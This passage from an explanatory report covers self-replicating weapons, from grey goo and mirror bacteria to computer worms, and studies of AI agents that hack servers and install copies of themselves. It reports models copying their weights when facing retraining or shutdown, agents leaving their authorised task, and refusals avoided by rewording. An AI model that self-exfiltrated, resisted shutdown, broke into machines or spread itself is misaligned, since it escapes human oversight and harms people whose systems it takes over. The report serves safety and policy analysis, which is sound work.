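With d at 10 seconds and τ at 100, one kilogram of defenders could contain ten kilograms of replicators. But enough defenders would already have to be in the right places.

The programmer Hal Finney objected that Freitas had matched very advanced defenders against clumsy attackers, and Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, quotes the objection and agrees. In one of Freitas's examples, about 10²¹ monitoring machines visit every plant and animal cell on Earth once a year, while his replicators waste more energy than green plants do. The right-hand column of the table shows how much this inefficiency matters. Drexler had suggested that very efficient machines might release as little as 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, and at that rate the heat limit would leave hours or minutes instead of months. McCluskey (2000), in *Re: poly: New paper on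 Grey Goo problem*, questioned whether all of the heat would necessarily hold the replicators back. Freitas had already answered part of this criticism by noting that nobody had a design anywhere near so efficient.

One of Freitas's other scenarios also weakens his claim that monitoring would give enough warning. Airborne replicators that lived on sunlight and carbon dioxide would multiply exponentially until they began to shade one another, after which their output would be constant. He estimated that instruments of the time could detect the dimming of the Sun when the population reached 1% of that size, three and a half hours before complete darkness. He suggested that better dust monitors could detect the replicators much earlier, but these would first have to be developed and installed.

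### Why Drexler gave up free-living assemblers

By 2003 Drexler no longer thought that molecular manufacturing needed small machines that roamed and copied themselves. In his letters to Smalley he described "nanofactories", desktop machines with computers, conveyors and fixed arms of different sizes, which would assemble molecules into parts and parts into products. A nanofactory could build another nanofactory, so their number could still grow exponentially.

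Chris Phoenix and Drexler made the full case in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004). They argued that a nanofactory would not need to move, find food or use natural materials, and that it would not mutate. A machine that did these things would be much harder to design and no better at making products. An accident with a nanofactory would therefore not produce grey goo. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler wrote that systems without self-replication were simpler and more efficient, and complained that fear of runaway machines had distracted people from strategic competition.

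The argument deals well with accidents but less well with malice, because someone who wanted a free-living replicator would not care that a nanofactory was more efficient. Phoenix and Drexler accepted this and wanted a ban on building such replicators. They expected arms races to be the larger danger, since a nanofactory could make huge numbers of ordinary weapons and governments would have much more reason to pay for those. If they were right, molecular manufacturing would work like the robot industries of the previous section, where only the factories multiply.

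### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Nearly all living things use left-handed amino acids in their proteins and right-handed sugars in their DNA. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Nobody has made one, but chemists have worked on individual mirror molecules for decades. These molecules may make useful drugs because the body is slow to break them down.

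In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (December 2024), Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues warned against creating mirror organisms. The group of 38, which included Nobel laureates, published a 299-page technical report alongside the warning. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of them had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal of their own research and changed their minds after studying the evidence. Their warning is therefore hard to dismiss as outsiders' dislike of synthetic biology.

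Living things recognise one another largely by the shapes of molecules, so the group argued that immune systems might fail to notice a mirror bacterium or respond too weakly to it. The viruses and predatory microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. A mirror bacterium would have trouble feeding, because it could not use many of the nutrients that other bacteria live on, but the group argued that a sufficiently robust one could survive on what remained and might spread through people, animals, plants and the wider environment.

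A slow-growing organism can do well if little kills it. Suppose an ordinary bacterium adds one new cell per cell each day but loses cells just as fast to viruses and predators, so its population stays level. A mirror bacterium that adds only a tenth as many cells but loses just 2% of its population a day would grow by 8% a day and double in about nine days. At that rate, a single cell could have a trillion descendants within a year. These numbers are invented, and the real growth and loss rates are unknown. If losses were 10% or more, the mirror population would not grow at all.

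British scientific advisers raised a related doubt, reported in KZ24 News' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* (2026). Reversed molecules might help a bacterium avoid the immune system, but they might also prevent it from using some of the mechanisms bacteria need to infect cells. A bacterium that was poor at entering cells could still be dangerous if it could grow in blood or soil, so the objection makes the worst outcomes less certain but does not rule them out.

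Estimates of when someone could make a mirror bacterium are vague. The 2024 group thought it was at least a decade away and would require major advances and a lot of money. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises a strategy from the research organisation RAND, which cites experts who expect it could happen within the next few decades. RAND argues that prevention has to come first because containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. RAND starts from the scientists' assessment, so it adds a policy argument but no new evidence that mirror bacteria would spread.

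By late 2026, institutions had mostly responded to the prospect of mirror life with warnings. Researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement, quoted by Think Global Health, that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned in 2026 that self-copying mirror cells could have catastrophic effects in some scenarios, and specialists met in Singapore on 28 September to discuss the problem. At the end of July, the RAND paper *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) found that governments had not yet set out policy responses. Proposals include refusing to fund the work and screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. Most would still allow research on separate mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce.

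### Limits outside the attacker's control

A shortage of materials could stop all three kinds of growth, but at very different points. An epidemic shrinks once so many people are immune that each case infects fewer than one other, which happens long before the disease runs out of people to infect. Freitas's replicators would slow down when they reached the heat limit and stop when they ran out of living matter. Mirror bacteria would stop multiplying when food became scarce, unless organisms that could eat them evolved first.

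None of these limits coincides with a border, so the weapon could also use the attacker's own people, crops and soil to multiply. A vaccine could protect the attacker's population against an ordinary disease, if it worked and enough people received it in time. A designer could make a machine depend on something that only he supplies. Freitas mentions one such design, the "broadcast architecture", in which replicators receive their instructions from outside and stop when the signal stops. That would make the weapon easier to control, but also easier for an enemy to jam.

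No comparable safeguard exists for mirror bacteria. RAND still expects that some governments or groups might want the bacteria because they believe they could control them as a weapon.

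## Computer worms: weapons that already copy themselves

Unlike mirror bacteria, self-copying software already exists, and states have used it as a weapon. Its growth is easier to measure than an epidemic's, because a worm has to cross a network to reach new computers, and researchers can record the traffic.

### How a worm spreads

A worm finds another computer, gets in, copies itself there and starts the copy, which then does the same. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) distinguishes worms, which run independently, from computer viruses, which attach themselves to other programs and run only when those programs do.

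An infected computer supplies the worm with a processor, electricity and a network connection. These are plentiful, so the scarce resource is usually a flaw that lets the worm in. In November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that could infect only two kinds of computer. According to Spafford, it tried to enter machines at the University of Pennsylvania 210 times in 12 hours and failed every time, because none of them was vulnerable.

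If a worm tries addresses at random, the stock of vulnerable machines determines its speed as well as its ceiling. Suppose each copy tries s addresses per second, and V of the A possible addresses belong to vulnerable machines. The early growth rate is then

g = sV/A

The internet of 2003 had about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so with 75,000 vulnerable machines, roughly one try in 57,000 would succeed. If owners repaired half of those machines, the worm could infect only half as many and would take twice as long to double. As the worm spreads, more of its tries reach computers that already have it, so growth slows, following the logistic curve.

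Patches help only if owners install them. Code Red's main outbreak in 2001 came 23 days after Microsoft published a patch for the flaw it used. Slammer appeared in 2003, about six months after Microsoft published the patch for the flaw it used.

### Morris, Code Red and Slammer

The Morris worm reportedly infected up to 6,000 of the more than 60,000 computers on the internet, according to *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by GAO, the US Congress's investigative agency. That number has a weak basis. According to the chronology in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, an MIT analysis, university staff told a television crew that about 10% of MIT's 2,000 machines had the worm. This was "a pure guess", and reporters applied the percentage to the whole internet.

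Nobody seems to have measured the worm's doubling time. If one copy became 6,000 in the first 12 hours, the population doubled about every 57 minutes. The figure of 6,000 is a guess, but if the true total was 3,000, the doubling time was only slightly longer, at about 62 minutes.

A design error helped to end the outbreak. The worm was supposed to limit the number of copies on each machine, but its check often failed, and copies accumulated until computers slowed down or crashed. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) describes this error as critical to the worm's failure, because the overload alerted people to it. University programmers then worked out repairs and removed the worm from most sites within two days. Many sites slowed this work by shutting down their email to keep the worm out. The worm had other ways in, and the shutdown delayed some messages about how to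 stop it by up to 20 hours.

The worm spread through both military and research networks, and the Pentagon cut the email links between the two for almost a day. Virus Bulletin reported that an industry association claimed $96 million in damage, while most knowledgeable observers accepted Spafford's figure of $200,000.

Code Red spread through web servers that ran Microsoft software. Its first version, in July 2001, spread slowly because every copy tried the same list of addresses in the same order. A version that gave each copy a different list appeared on 19 July and infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours, according to *Code-Red* by Moore, Shannon and Brown. CAIDA (2001), the internet research group that tracked the outbreak, counted 136 American military addresses among them.

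The growth was already slowing when the worm stopped spreading at midnight, as its author had programmed it to do. It started again on 1 August and reached about 275,000 computers that day, fewer than in the first outbreak, probably because owners had repaired some machines in the meantime. Moore and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $2.6 billion for the cost of Code Red and its successors. The worm also crashed some printers and routers that it could not infect.

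Slammer was much faster. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, compared with about every 37 minutes for Code Red. After about three minutes, the copies were sending so much traffic that they slowed one another down. Slammer infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 computers in all. Many sites began blocking its traffic within an hour, which relieved the networks but came too late to prevent infections.

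The published doubling times may be too long. The Slammer study estimates that each copy infected about seven machines a minute and converts this to a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, but that is the average time a copy needed to infect one more machine. New copies start spreading immediately, so the population would double in about 5.9 seconds by the formula T = 0.693/g. Code Red's fitted growth rate of 1.6 per hour gives a doubling time of 26 minutes instead of 37. At that rate, one copy would become 359,000 in about eight hours. Neither correction changes the conclusion that people cannot react quickly enough to stop a worm like Slammer.

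Slammer carried no instructions to do damage, but *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that its traffic disrupted cash machines, airline flights and an emergency call centre's computer terminals. A worm can therefore cause serious harm simply by multiplying, which makes it hard to build one that is harmless outside its target.

### Stuxnet

The Stuxnet worm copied itself among ordinary Windows computers but was designed to sabotage industrial equipment only if it detected a particular configuration. Its target was almost certainly Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Press reports attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, which have never acknowledged it.

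According to Symantec, an American security company, an earlier version was in circulation by November 2007 and spread only through infected project files for the engineering software that programs such equipment. Later versions could also spread through local networks and on USB drives. Langner (2013) suggests in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that the attackers may have lost their direct route to the plant's computers. He adds that self-replication could have carried the worm into secret nuclear sites that the attackers did not know about. If he is right, they accepted wider spread to reach machines that they could no longer access directly or did not know about.

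The worm spread far beyond those machines. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* counted about 100,000 infected computers in more than 155 countries by late September 2010, about 60% of them in Iran. Symantec traced 12,000 infections to ten initial ones at five organisations with a presence in Iran, and thinks the worm escaped through their partner organisations. If those ten led to all 100,000, the number of infected computers doubled about every five weeks on average, far more slowly than Slammer's did.

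Even the makers may not have been able to predict how far a release would spread. The March 2010 version accounts for 69% of the infections in Symantec's sample, all traced to a single initial infection. An almost identical version the following month spread much less. Symantec suggests the March infection may have started in a less secure department, but warns that the small sample could be misleading.

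The makers built some limits into the worm. An infected USB drive passed it to at most three computers, and it was set to stop spreading on 24 June 2012. The makers could also send commands to copies with an internet connection. But the computers that mattered most were probably offline, so each copy had to carry everything it needed for the sabotage and act without further commands.

Stuxnet probably caused damage at Natanz. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* finds that the timing of Iran's removal of about 1,000 centrifuges fits an attack in 2009, though timing alone cannot prove the cause. After the worm was discovered in mid-2010, Microsoft fixed the flaws the worm had used. Symantec thinks the attackers had probably completed their initial attack by then, so the discovery may have done little to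 hinder that attack.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

The WannaCry worm began spreading on 12 May 2017 and reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It encrypted their files and displayed a ransom demand. Hospitals in England cancelled thousands of appointments. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, accidentally stopped most of the outbreak within hours. He noticed an unregistered web address in the worm's code and registered it to track infections. He didn't know that each new copy tried to contact that address and shut itself down if it got an answer. It's unclear whether the makers included the address so they could stop the worm or so it could detect researchers' test machines, but anyone who found the address could have registered it with the same effect.

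NotPetya followed on 27 June 2017. The attackers hid it in an update to an accounting program that many businesses in Ukraine used for their taxes, so most of the first victims were there. It then spread through the internal networks of companies with offices in the country. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying could not restore the data, and its real purpose was probably destruction.

NotPetya shut down much of the computer network of the Danish shipping company Maersk, which rebuilt about 49,000 machines and estimated its losses at up to $300 million. The American drug company Merck and the delivery company FedEx also lost hundreds of millions of dollars each. A White House estimate put the total damage at about $10 billion. The United States, Britain and several allies attributed the attack to Russia's military, but Russia denies responsibility. If they are right, the weapon also hit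 a Russian state company, the oil producer Rosneft, which reported an attack the same day.

WannaCry and NotPetya both used a break-in tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and then lost control of. Microsoft had issued a fix in March, and WannaCry had publicly shown why it was needed, but NotPetya still found vulnerable machines six weeks after WannaCry. NotPetya also used login details it found on infected computers to enter machines that had the fix.

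### Spread against control

| Worm | Apparent aim | Computers reached | What limited or ended the growth | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, 1988 | Unclear | Perhaps 6,000 | Overload exposed it; programmers removed it | $200,000 to $96 million |
| Code Red, 2001 | Attack on a White House website | Over 359,000 | Its own stop date; few vulnerable machines left | Over $2.6 billion, with successors |
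| Slammer, 2003 | None apparent | At least 75,000 | Network congestion; few vulnerable machines left | Disrupted banks, flights and emergency services |
| Stuxnet, 2009–10 | Sabotage at one type of site | About 100,000 | Built-in limits; repairs after discovery | Probably about 1,000 centrifuges |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Ransom | Over 200,000 | A researcher registered a web address | Disrupted hospitals and companies |
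| NotPetya, 2017 | Damage to Ukraine | Unknown; 49,000 rebuilt at Maersk alone | Spread mainly within connected company networks | About $10 billion |

A worm is most useful to an attacker who can't reach the target directly or doesn't know exactly where it is. But the worm then has to enter many other machines, and the attacker can't choose them all in advance. Stuxnet's makers limited the harm by restricting which machines it would damage more tightly than which machines it could infect. NotPetya's makers started its spread in Ukraine but gave it no comparable way to check whether a victim was Ukrainian, so it did the same damage to companies elsewhere.

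Stuxnet's precision took a lot of work. Symantec estimates that five to ten core developers spent about six months on it, not counting testers and managers, and that they needed detailed plans of the target and a replica of its equipment. Limiting a worm to one country in the same way would be difficult, because an ordinary office computer in Ukraine is much like one in Denmark.

Limiting how many machines a worm enters also makes it less likely to reach an isolated target, and a worm with an early stop date may expire before it gets there. A stop date can also fail if the infected computer's clock is wrong, and defenders can use an off switch like WannaCry's to stop the worm themselves.

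Spreading also gives copies of the weapon to people who can study it. A missile usually destroys itself on impact, but each infected computer may hold a working copy of the worm. Eichin and Rochlis worried about this in 1988. After reconstructing the Morris worm's code, the teams at MIT and Berkeley decided not to publish it because they feared someone would release a more damaging version before owners had repaired their machines.

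### Whether militaries will use such weapons

In the early 1980s, researchers at Xerox wrote some of the earliest worms, which moved between computers to do useful work such as posting announcements. Moore and colleagues write that researchers abandoned worms as tools after concluding that a malfunction could have dire consequences. Stuxnet and NotPetya suggest that governments may accept that risk if the target is valuable enough or if they care little about other victims.

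The penalties for losing control of a worm have been modest. The United States imposed sanctions over NotPetya and charged Russian military intelligence officers, but neither it nor its allies responded with military force. A government that expects similar treatment has only limited reason to hold back.

Still, worms have not become routine weapons, although in 2003 Moore and colleagues advised treating fast worms as standard tools in an attacker's arsenal. Most state cyber operations that have since become public were break-ins that people directed, and only a few used weapons that spread by themselves. This count may be misleading, because the worms that outsiders discover are the ones that spread widely. A government could have used a slow, tightly limited worm that nobody noticed.

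Governments can also attack many machines at once without self-replication. In February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems by sending them commands from the operator's own management network. Western governments again blamed Russia. The attack still caused damage abroad, cutting the remote connection to thousands of wind turbines in Germany. But it could not spread from one modem to another, so it could disable no more modems than the network contained.

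Computer damage is usually easier to reverse than an epidemic. After NotPetya, Maersk reinstalled most of its systems in about ten days. Russia's apparent willingness to release NotPetya is therefore only weak evidence that it, or any other government, would release a contagious disease or a physical machine that copies itself.

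## AI systems that install copies of themselves

The Slammer worm fitted into a single network packet of about 400 bytes, but an AI agent that copies itself has to move far more data. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose weights take up about 119 gigabytes, roughly 300 million times as much, and which runs only on servers with expensive AI chips. But an agent can work out how to enter and set up an unfamiliar computer, while Slammer could use only the one flaw its author had chosen.

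### The four capabilities

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published RepliBench, a set of tests that divides self-replication into four domains:

- Obtaining resources. The system needs a computer to run on, so it must either find money to rent a server or take over a machine that belongs to someone else.
- Obtaining the weights. A closed model's weights sit on its developer's servers, and the system would have to steal them. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model.
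- Setting up a copy. The system has to install software on the new machine, load the weights, start the agent program and check that it responds.
- Staying in operation. The copy has to survive restarts, unpaid bills and people who try to remove it.

Air and colleagues report that the best model in the original tests, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. A task counted as a success if at least one of ten attempts worked. This measure is generous, because a model that succeeds in only 7% of single attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten. That success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, but not for an agent whose first failure alerts a defender.

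The institute's researchers concluded that the models of early 2025 did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. The models could rent servers, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies running for long periods.

RepliBench tested each stage separately, so it could not measure how often a whole attempt would succeed. If each of four stages worked half the time, independently of the others, all four would work in only about 6% of attempts. But an agent may be able to skip a stage. It doesn't need to pay for a server if it takes one over, or to steal weights from a developer if it runs on an open-weight model.

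### Installing a working copy

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole installation but gave the agents access to the new machine. Their first study ran ten trials each on a model from Meta and one from Alibaba. BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* reports that the Meta model produced a working copy in 50% of trials and the Alibaba model in 90%. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) then extended the test to 32 models, 11 of which copied themselves at least once in ten trials.

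The researchers told each agent to replicate itself and gave it login details for a service that would allocate it a container, a sealed-off software environment that behaves like a separate computer. The agent had to log in, copy its program and weights across, install the necessary software and start everything in the right order. The researchers had deliberately left some software off the list that came with the program, so the agent also had to work out what was missing. A trial succeeded if the copy was running and answered a greeting. The time limit was two hours for larger models and 40 minutes for smaller ones.

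The two most successful models in the larger study copied themselves in 70% of trials. A model with about 14 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) did so in 30%, and Pan and colleagues note that a model of this size can run on a mid-range personal computer. Models that scored higher on a general test of ability tended to copy themselves more often.

The Fudan results are good evidence that ordinary models could already install copies of themselves in early 2025. They are much weaker evidence about the other capabilities, because the agents did not have to earn money or break into anything, both containers were on the same physical server, and nobody tried to remove the copies afterwards.

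Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, also required their agents to break into a second computer. The agents then had to install a model and an agent program there and start both. A run counted as a success if the installed model answered requests. The open-weight models, all from Alibaba's Qwen family, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models could not reach their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead.

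| Model | What it installed | Working copies in runs without a refusal | Share of all runs, including refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 | 0% |
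| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 4 of 31 (13%) | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |

The Claude models very quickly got better at installing copies on the computers they broke into. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 runs but usually failed to transfer the weights. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 runs and completed the installation in 29. The targets were too easy to show whether the models also got better at breaking in. Each had one simple flaw, no defences, and login details stored where real applications rarely keep them. The researchers also told the agents which computer to attack.

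Opus 4.6's 81% success rate is for installing a weaker model, Qwen, not for copying itself. Qwen copied itself in only 19% of its own runs, and a population that started this way would depend on that lower rate from the second generation on.

Casanova-Mazet, quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, thought the "genuinely new" part was the trajectory. The trend is based on three releases from each company, all tested against the same easy target. It is therefore better evidence that installation will soon be routine than evidence about what will happen on well-defended networks.

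### From one copy to a population

Palisade's team also tested whether the copies could copy themselves, starting from saved images of machines on which Qwen3.5-122B had installed itself. Excluding refusals, the copies succeeded against new targets in 9% of second-generation runs and 6% of third-generation runs. The targets had different flaws, so the drop from the original's 19% does not show that the copies were less capable.

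The team then gave the smaller Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a server in Canada. The agent installed a copy of itself on a server in the United States, and each new copy installed the next, first in Finland and then in India. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, about 54 minutes each, and the researchers ended the experiment there. At the main tests' 33% success rate per step, a chain of three would succeed about 4% of the time. This single run proves that such a chain is possible, but not how reliable it is.

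The number of copies could grow even if most attempts failed. If every copy of Qwen3.6-27B made one attempt every 54 minutes and a third of them worked, the number of copies would double about every 2 hours and 10 minutes. This assumes that no copy is lost and that another suitable server is always within reach. Air and colleagues think that finding vulnerable servers with the right chips is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory, but they did not test that step.

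Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), a team led from the University of Toronto, tested an AI-driven worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. They built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices, and ran the worm on it 15 times for seven days each. On average, the worm copied itself to 20.4 machines per run, and the longest chains of copies reached seven generations.

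Unlike the older worms, the Toronto worm examined each machine and wrote an attack for it, so fixing one flaw blocked only one way in. It could also use flaws published after its model was trained. When the researchers gave it public documents about three recent sets of flaws, it took full control of the affected machines in 41 of 67 attempts. Only 44% of its attempts on the main network succeeded, but the copies kept returning to machines where earlier attempts had failed.

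The test conditions strongly favoured the worm. Guan and colleagues gave every machine at least one security flaw and installed no antivirus software, intrusion detection or active firewall. They also wrote tools that automated much of the copying. With these tools, the worm copied itself to 88% of the machines it had taken over, but its model often made installation errors without them.

On average, the number of machines the worm infected rose roughly linearly at first, then more slowly as the easy targets ran out, so its growth was exponential only briefly, if at all. Going from one machine to about 21 in a week is a doubling every 38 hours, compared with less than an hour for Code Red in 2001. A network of 33 machines may be too small for exponential growth to show clearly. But the worm might also have spread more slowly without the pool of chips that the researchers provided for all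 its copies to share. A worm that started with one chip might have waited much longer for its model's answers.

### Television boxes and other cheap devices

The AI chips that these worms need are much rarer than ordinary computers. On 12 October 2026, William Zhou and Daniel Freeman of Anthropic published experiments on whether AI models could spread through cheap household devices instead. They discuss Kimwolf, a network built by infecting more than two million devices, mostly unbranded Android television boxes. These boxes are plentiful and badly protected, but they have very little computing power.

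According to Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*, the team bought 15 such boxes for about $55 each and ran one AI model across all of them, each doing part of the work. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), a commentary hostile to Anthropic, gives the speed as 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a word or part of a word, so this is about 25,000 words a day. An agent may need to produce a lot of text to set up an unfamiliar machine, so a copy could plausibly take days.

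No single box runs the model in this arrangement, so the replicating unit would be the group of 15 boxes. Two million boxes would make about 133,000 groups. iXBT's *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026) reports that two million devices would have the combined computing power of about 40 specialised AI chips. All 133,000 copies together could therefore do less work than a modest rack of servers.

Anthropic tested installation and spread separately. A model with 9 billion parameters got a small model running on eight of nine types of hardware, from hobbyist circuit boards to Mac computers. To test spread, Anthropic simulated a network of eight Android devices in Google's cloud. Only one open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, reliably completed the whole sequence of finding a device, copying files to it, starting a model and moving on to the next. It reached all eight devices in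 four of five trials.

GLM-5.2 is far too large to run on a television box. Freedom Bunker reports that the model ran on a separate server and installed a small Llama model on each device. The researchers had left the devices without passwords, so the trials hardly tested whether GLM-5.2 could break in. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that small models completed many of the individual steps but struggled with the full sequence. There is not yet a model both small enough to run on the devices and capable enough to do what GLM-5.2 did.

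Anthropic expects small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. According to iXBT, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a slightly longer estimate of six to 12 months. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, told AFP that the findings resembled other recent work but that nobody had independently verified the findings. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026), which carries the AFP report, Zhou and Freeman say their estimate of the speed and extent of spread is rough because it relies on one kind of device and one past outbreak.

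Defenders would have a better chance against an AI worm that copied itself slowly. If its population doubled every three days, one copy would need about nine weeks to become two million. iXBT cites a clean-up in which internet providers removed 92% of another network of hijacked devices, Mirai, in 14 days. If providers could remove an AI worm at the same steady rate, its population would shrink if it would otherwise take more than about 3.8 days to double. A worm that would otherwise double every three days would still grow, but only about a quarter as fast as it would without removals.

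The worm might be harder to remove than Mirai if it could adapt to the clean-up, as Anthropic's researchers expect. Many of the devices would also remain vulnerable after cleaning. The security expert Bruce Schneier told Scripps News that owners often cannot fix a flaw in a cheap device and have to replace it.

### What the copy contains

An AI agent consists of a model, its instructions, any notes it has kept, and a program that carries out the model's commands. The agent can quickly copy everything but the model and run it on a weak computer, but unless it also copies the model's weights, whoever hosts the model can still stop the copy.

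Pan and colleagues mostly left closed models out of their tests for this reason. The five sets of copies below varied a good deal in how independent they were.

| Experiment | What the agent copied | Where the copies' model ran | Could closing one server stop every copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan | Its weights and program | In the new container | Yes, because all containers shared one physical server; not if they were on separate machines |
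| Palisade, Qwen models | Its weights, program and instructions | On the new machine | No, once the copy was on a separate server |
| Palisade, Claude and GPT | Qwen's weights and an agent program | On the new machine | It would stop the parent but not the copies |
| Toronto, main runs | Its program | In a shared pool of chips | Yes, if it controlled access to the pool |
| Anthropic, eight devices | A small Llama model | On the devices, under the direction of GLM-5.2 elsewhere | It would stop the spread, though the small models could keep running |

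In a separate experiment, Guan and colleagues tested full copying, including the model, on machines with their own AI chips. It worked in 22 of 32 attempts. Outside the laboratory, their worm would combine both methods, installing the model on machines with suitable chips and having copies on weaker machines send their queries there. Only five of the 33 machines in the test network were designated as hosts with AI chips. A defender who found and disconnected all such machines would leave the remaining copies without a model to use.

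That defence is less certain with an open-weight model, because the attacker can set up the same model on another server. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded Qwen's weights from the public site Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine, though nobody had suggested this. Removing the weights from one site would help little once thousands of people had downloaded them.

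Notes passed from one copy to the next can also improve how later generations perform. In one of Anthropic's experiments, each copy left its successors notes on which strategies had worked and which had failed. The success rate of the small model Qwen3.5-9B rose from 45% in the first generation to as high as 84% in later ones, even though its weights stayed the same. Notes let an agent pass on what it has learned, unlike the random copying errors in von Neumann's design, so a population could improve without new training.

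Instructions can spread without an agent program of their own. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which a piece of text spread between AI applications by getting each application's model to reproduce it. Like a virus in a cell, the text relied entirely on machinery already there. The companies running those models could stop the text from spreading at their own servers.

### A review that stops before 2026

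Uuk, Koivula and colleagues reviewed the evidence on autonomous replication in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) and judged it to be conflicting. Their review was published in October 2026, but it does not cover that year's experiments by the Palisade, Toronto and Anthropic teams because they stopped searching for studies in August 2025.

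The reviewers scored 19 studies on whether each measured what it claimed to, covered the whole capability and applied outside the laboratory. Only two tested replication. The reviewers counted Pan and colleagues' study as weak evidence that AI systems can replicate and RepliBench as weak evidence that they cannot. Because the evidence was evenly split, their rules gave replication the verdict "speculative", which is also their label for very poor evidence.

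The two studies conflict less than this verdict suggests, and their results can both be true. RepliBench found that models could do many parts of the job but not all, while the Fudan team supplied some of the difficult parts and found that models could do the rest. Uuk and colleagues themselves call the studies complementary and write that neither shows sustained replication against a realistic series of obstacles.

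Adding the 2026 studies would probably raise the rating to "weakly plausible". If the Palisade and Toronto papers scored about as well as the Fudan paper, three studies would count in favor and one, RepliBench, against. Further studies could not raise the rating to "highly plausible" while RepliBench still counted against it, because the rules forbid that rating when any study gives even weak evidence to the contrary. This is a strange rule for a capability that is changing quickly, since a failure by a model from early 2025 does not contradict a success by a newer one.

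The reviewers' concern about artificial conditions still applies. Palisade used easy targets, Toronto used an undefended network, and Anthropic used devices without passwords. None of the experiments shows a population of copies surviving for weeks while people try to remove it.

### Ability and inclination

All these experiments mainly measure what AI systems can do when told to copy themselves. The evidence on whether they would try without being told is more mixed.

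Some models have tried to copy themselves under particular conditions. Air and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Zhang and others in which more than half of the models tried to replicate when they were under pressure in their work and had access to a computer cluster. In another experiment, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. When it later had a chance to copy its weights out, it did so in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control group. Pan and colleagues also report cases in which an agent working on an unrelated task came across plans to shut it down and copied itself without being told to.

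Researchers had designed these situations to provoke the behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, although the models' scores on tests of this ability had risen from 5% to 60% since 2023. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 acted outside their authorised task, but they were apparently trying to find the answers to a test, not to copy themselves.

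In Palisade's first-step tests, some models also refused to take part, including Qwen3.5-122B in 62% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 56%. The refusals were inconsistent, though, and the researchers could often avoid them by describing the task differently. Anyone with an open-weight model can also train it not to refuse.

When an attacker deliberately uses an AI system as a weapon, its ability to copy itself matters much more than its inclination to do so, because the attacker can supply the goal. In Palisade's chain across four countries, each copy received the original instruction from the one before it, without a person repeating it. Chandrasekaran, the Illinois engineer, thinks people who use AI to improve their hacking are currently a bigger threat than AI systems that act on their own.

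## The argument that autonomy turns numbers into mass destruction

A weapon doesn't have to copy itself to become a weapon of mass destruction, according to Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist behind the film *Slaughterbots*. He thinks it is enough for the weapon to be cheap and to need no operator. His argument has five steps:

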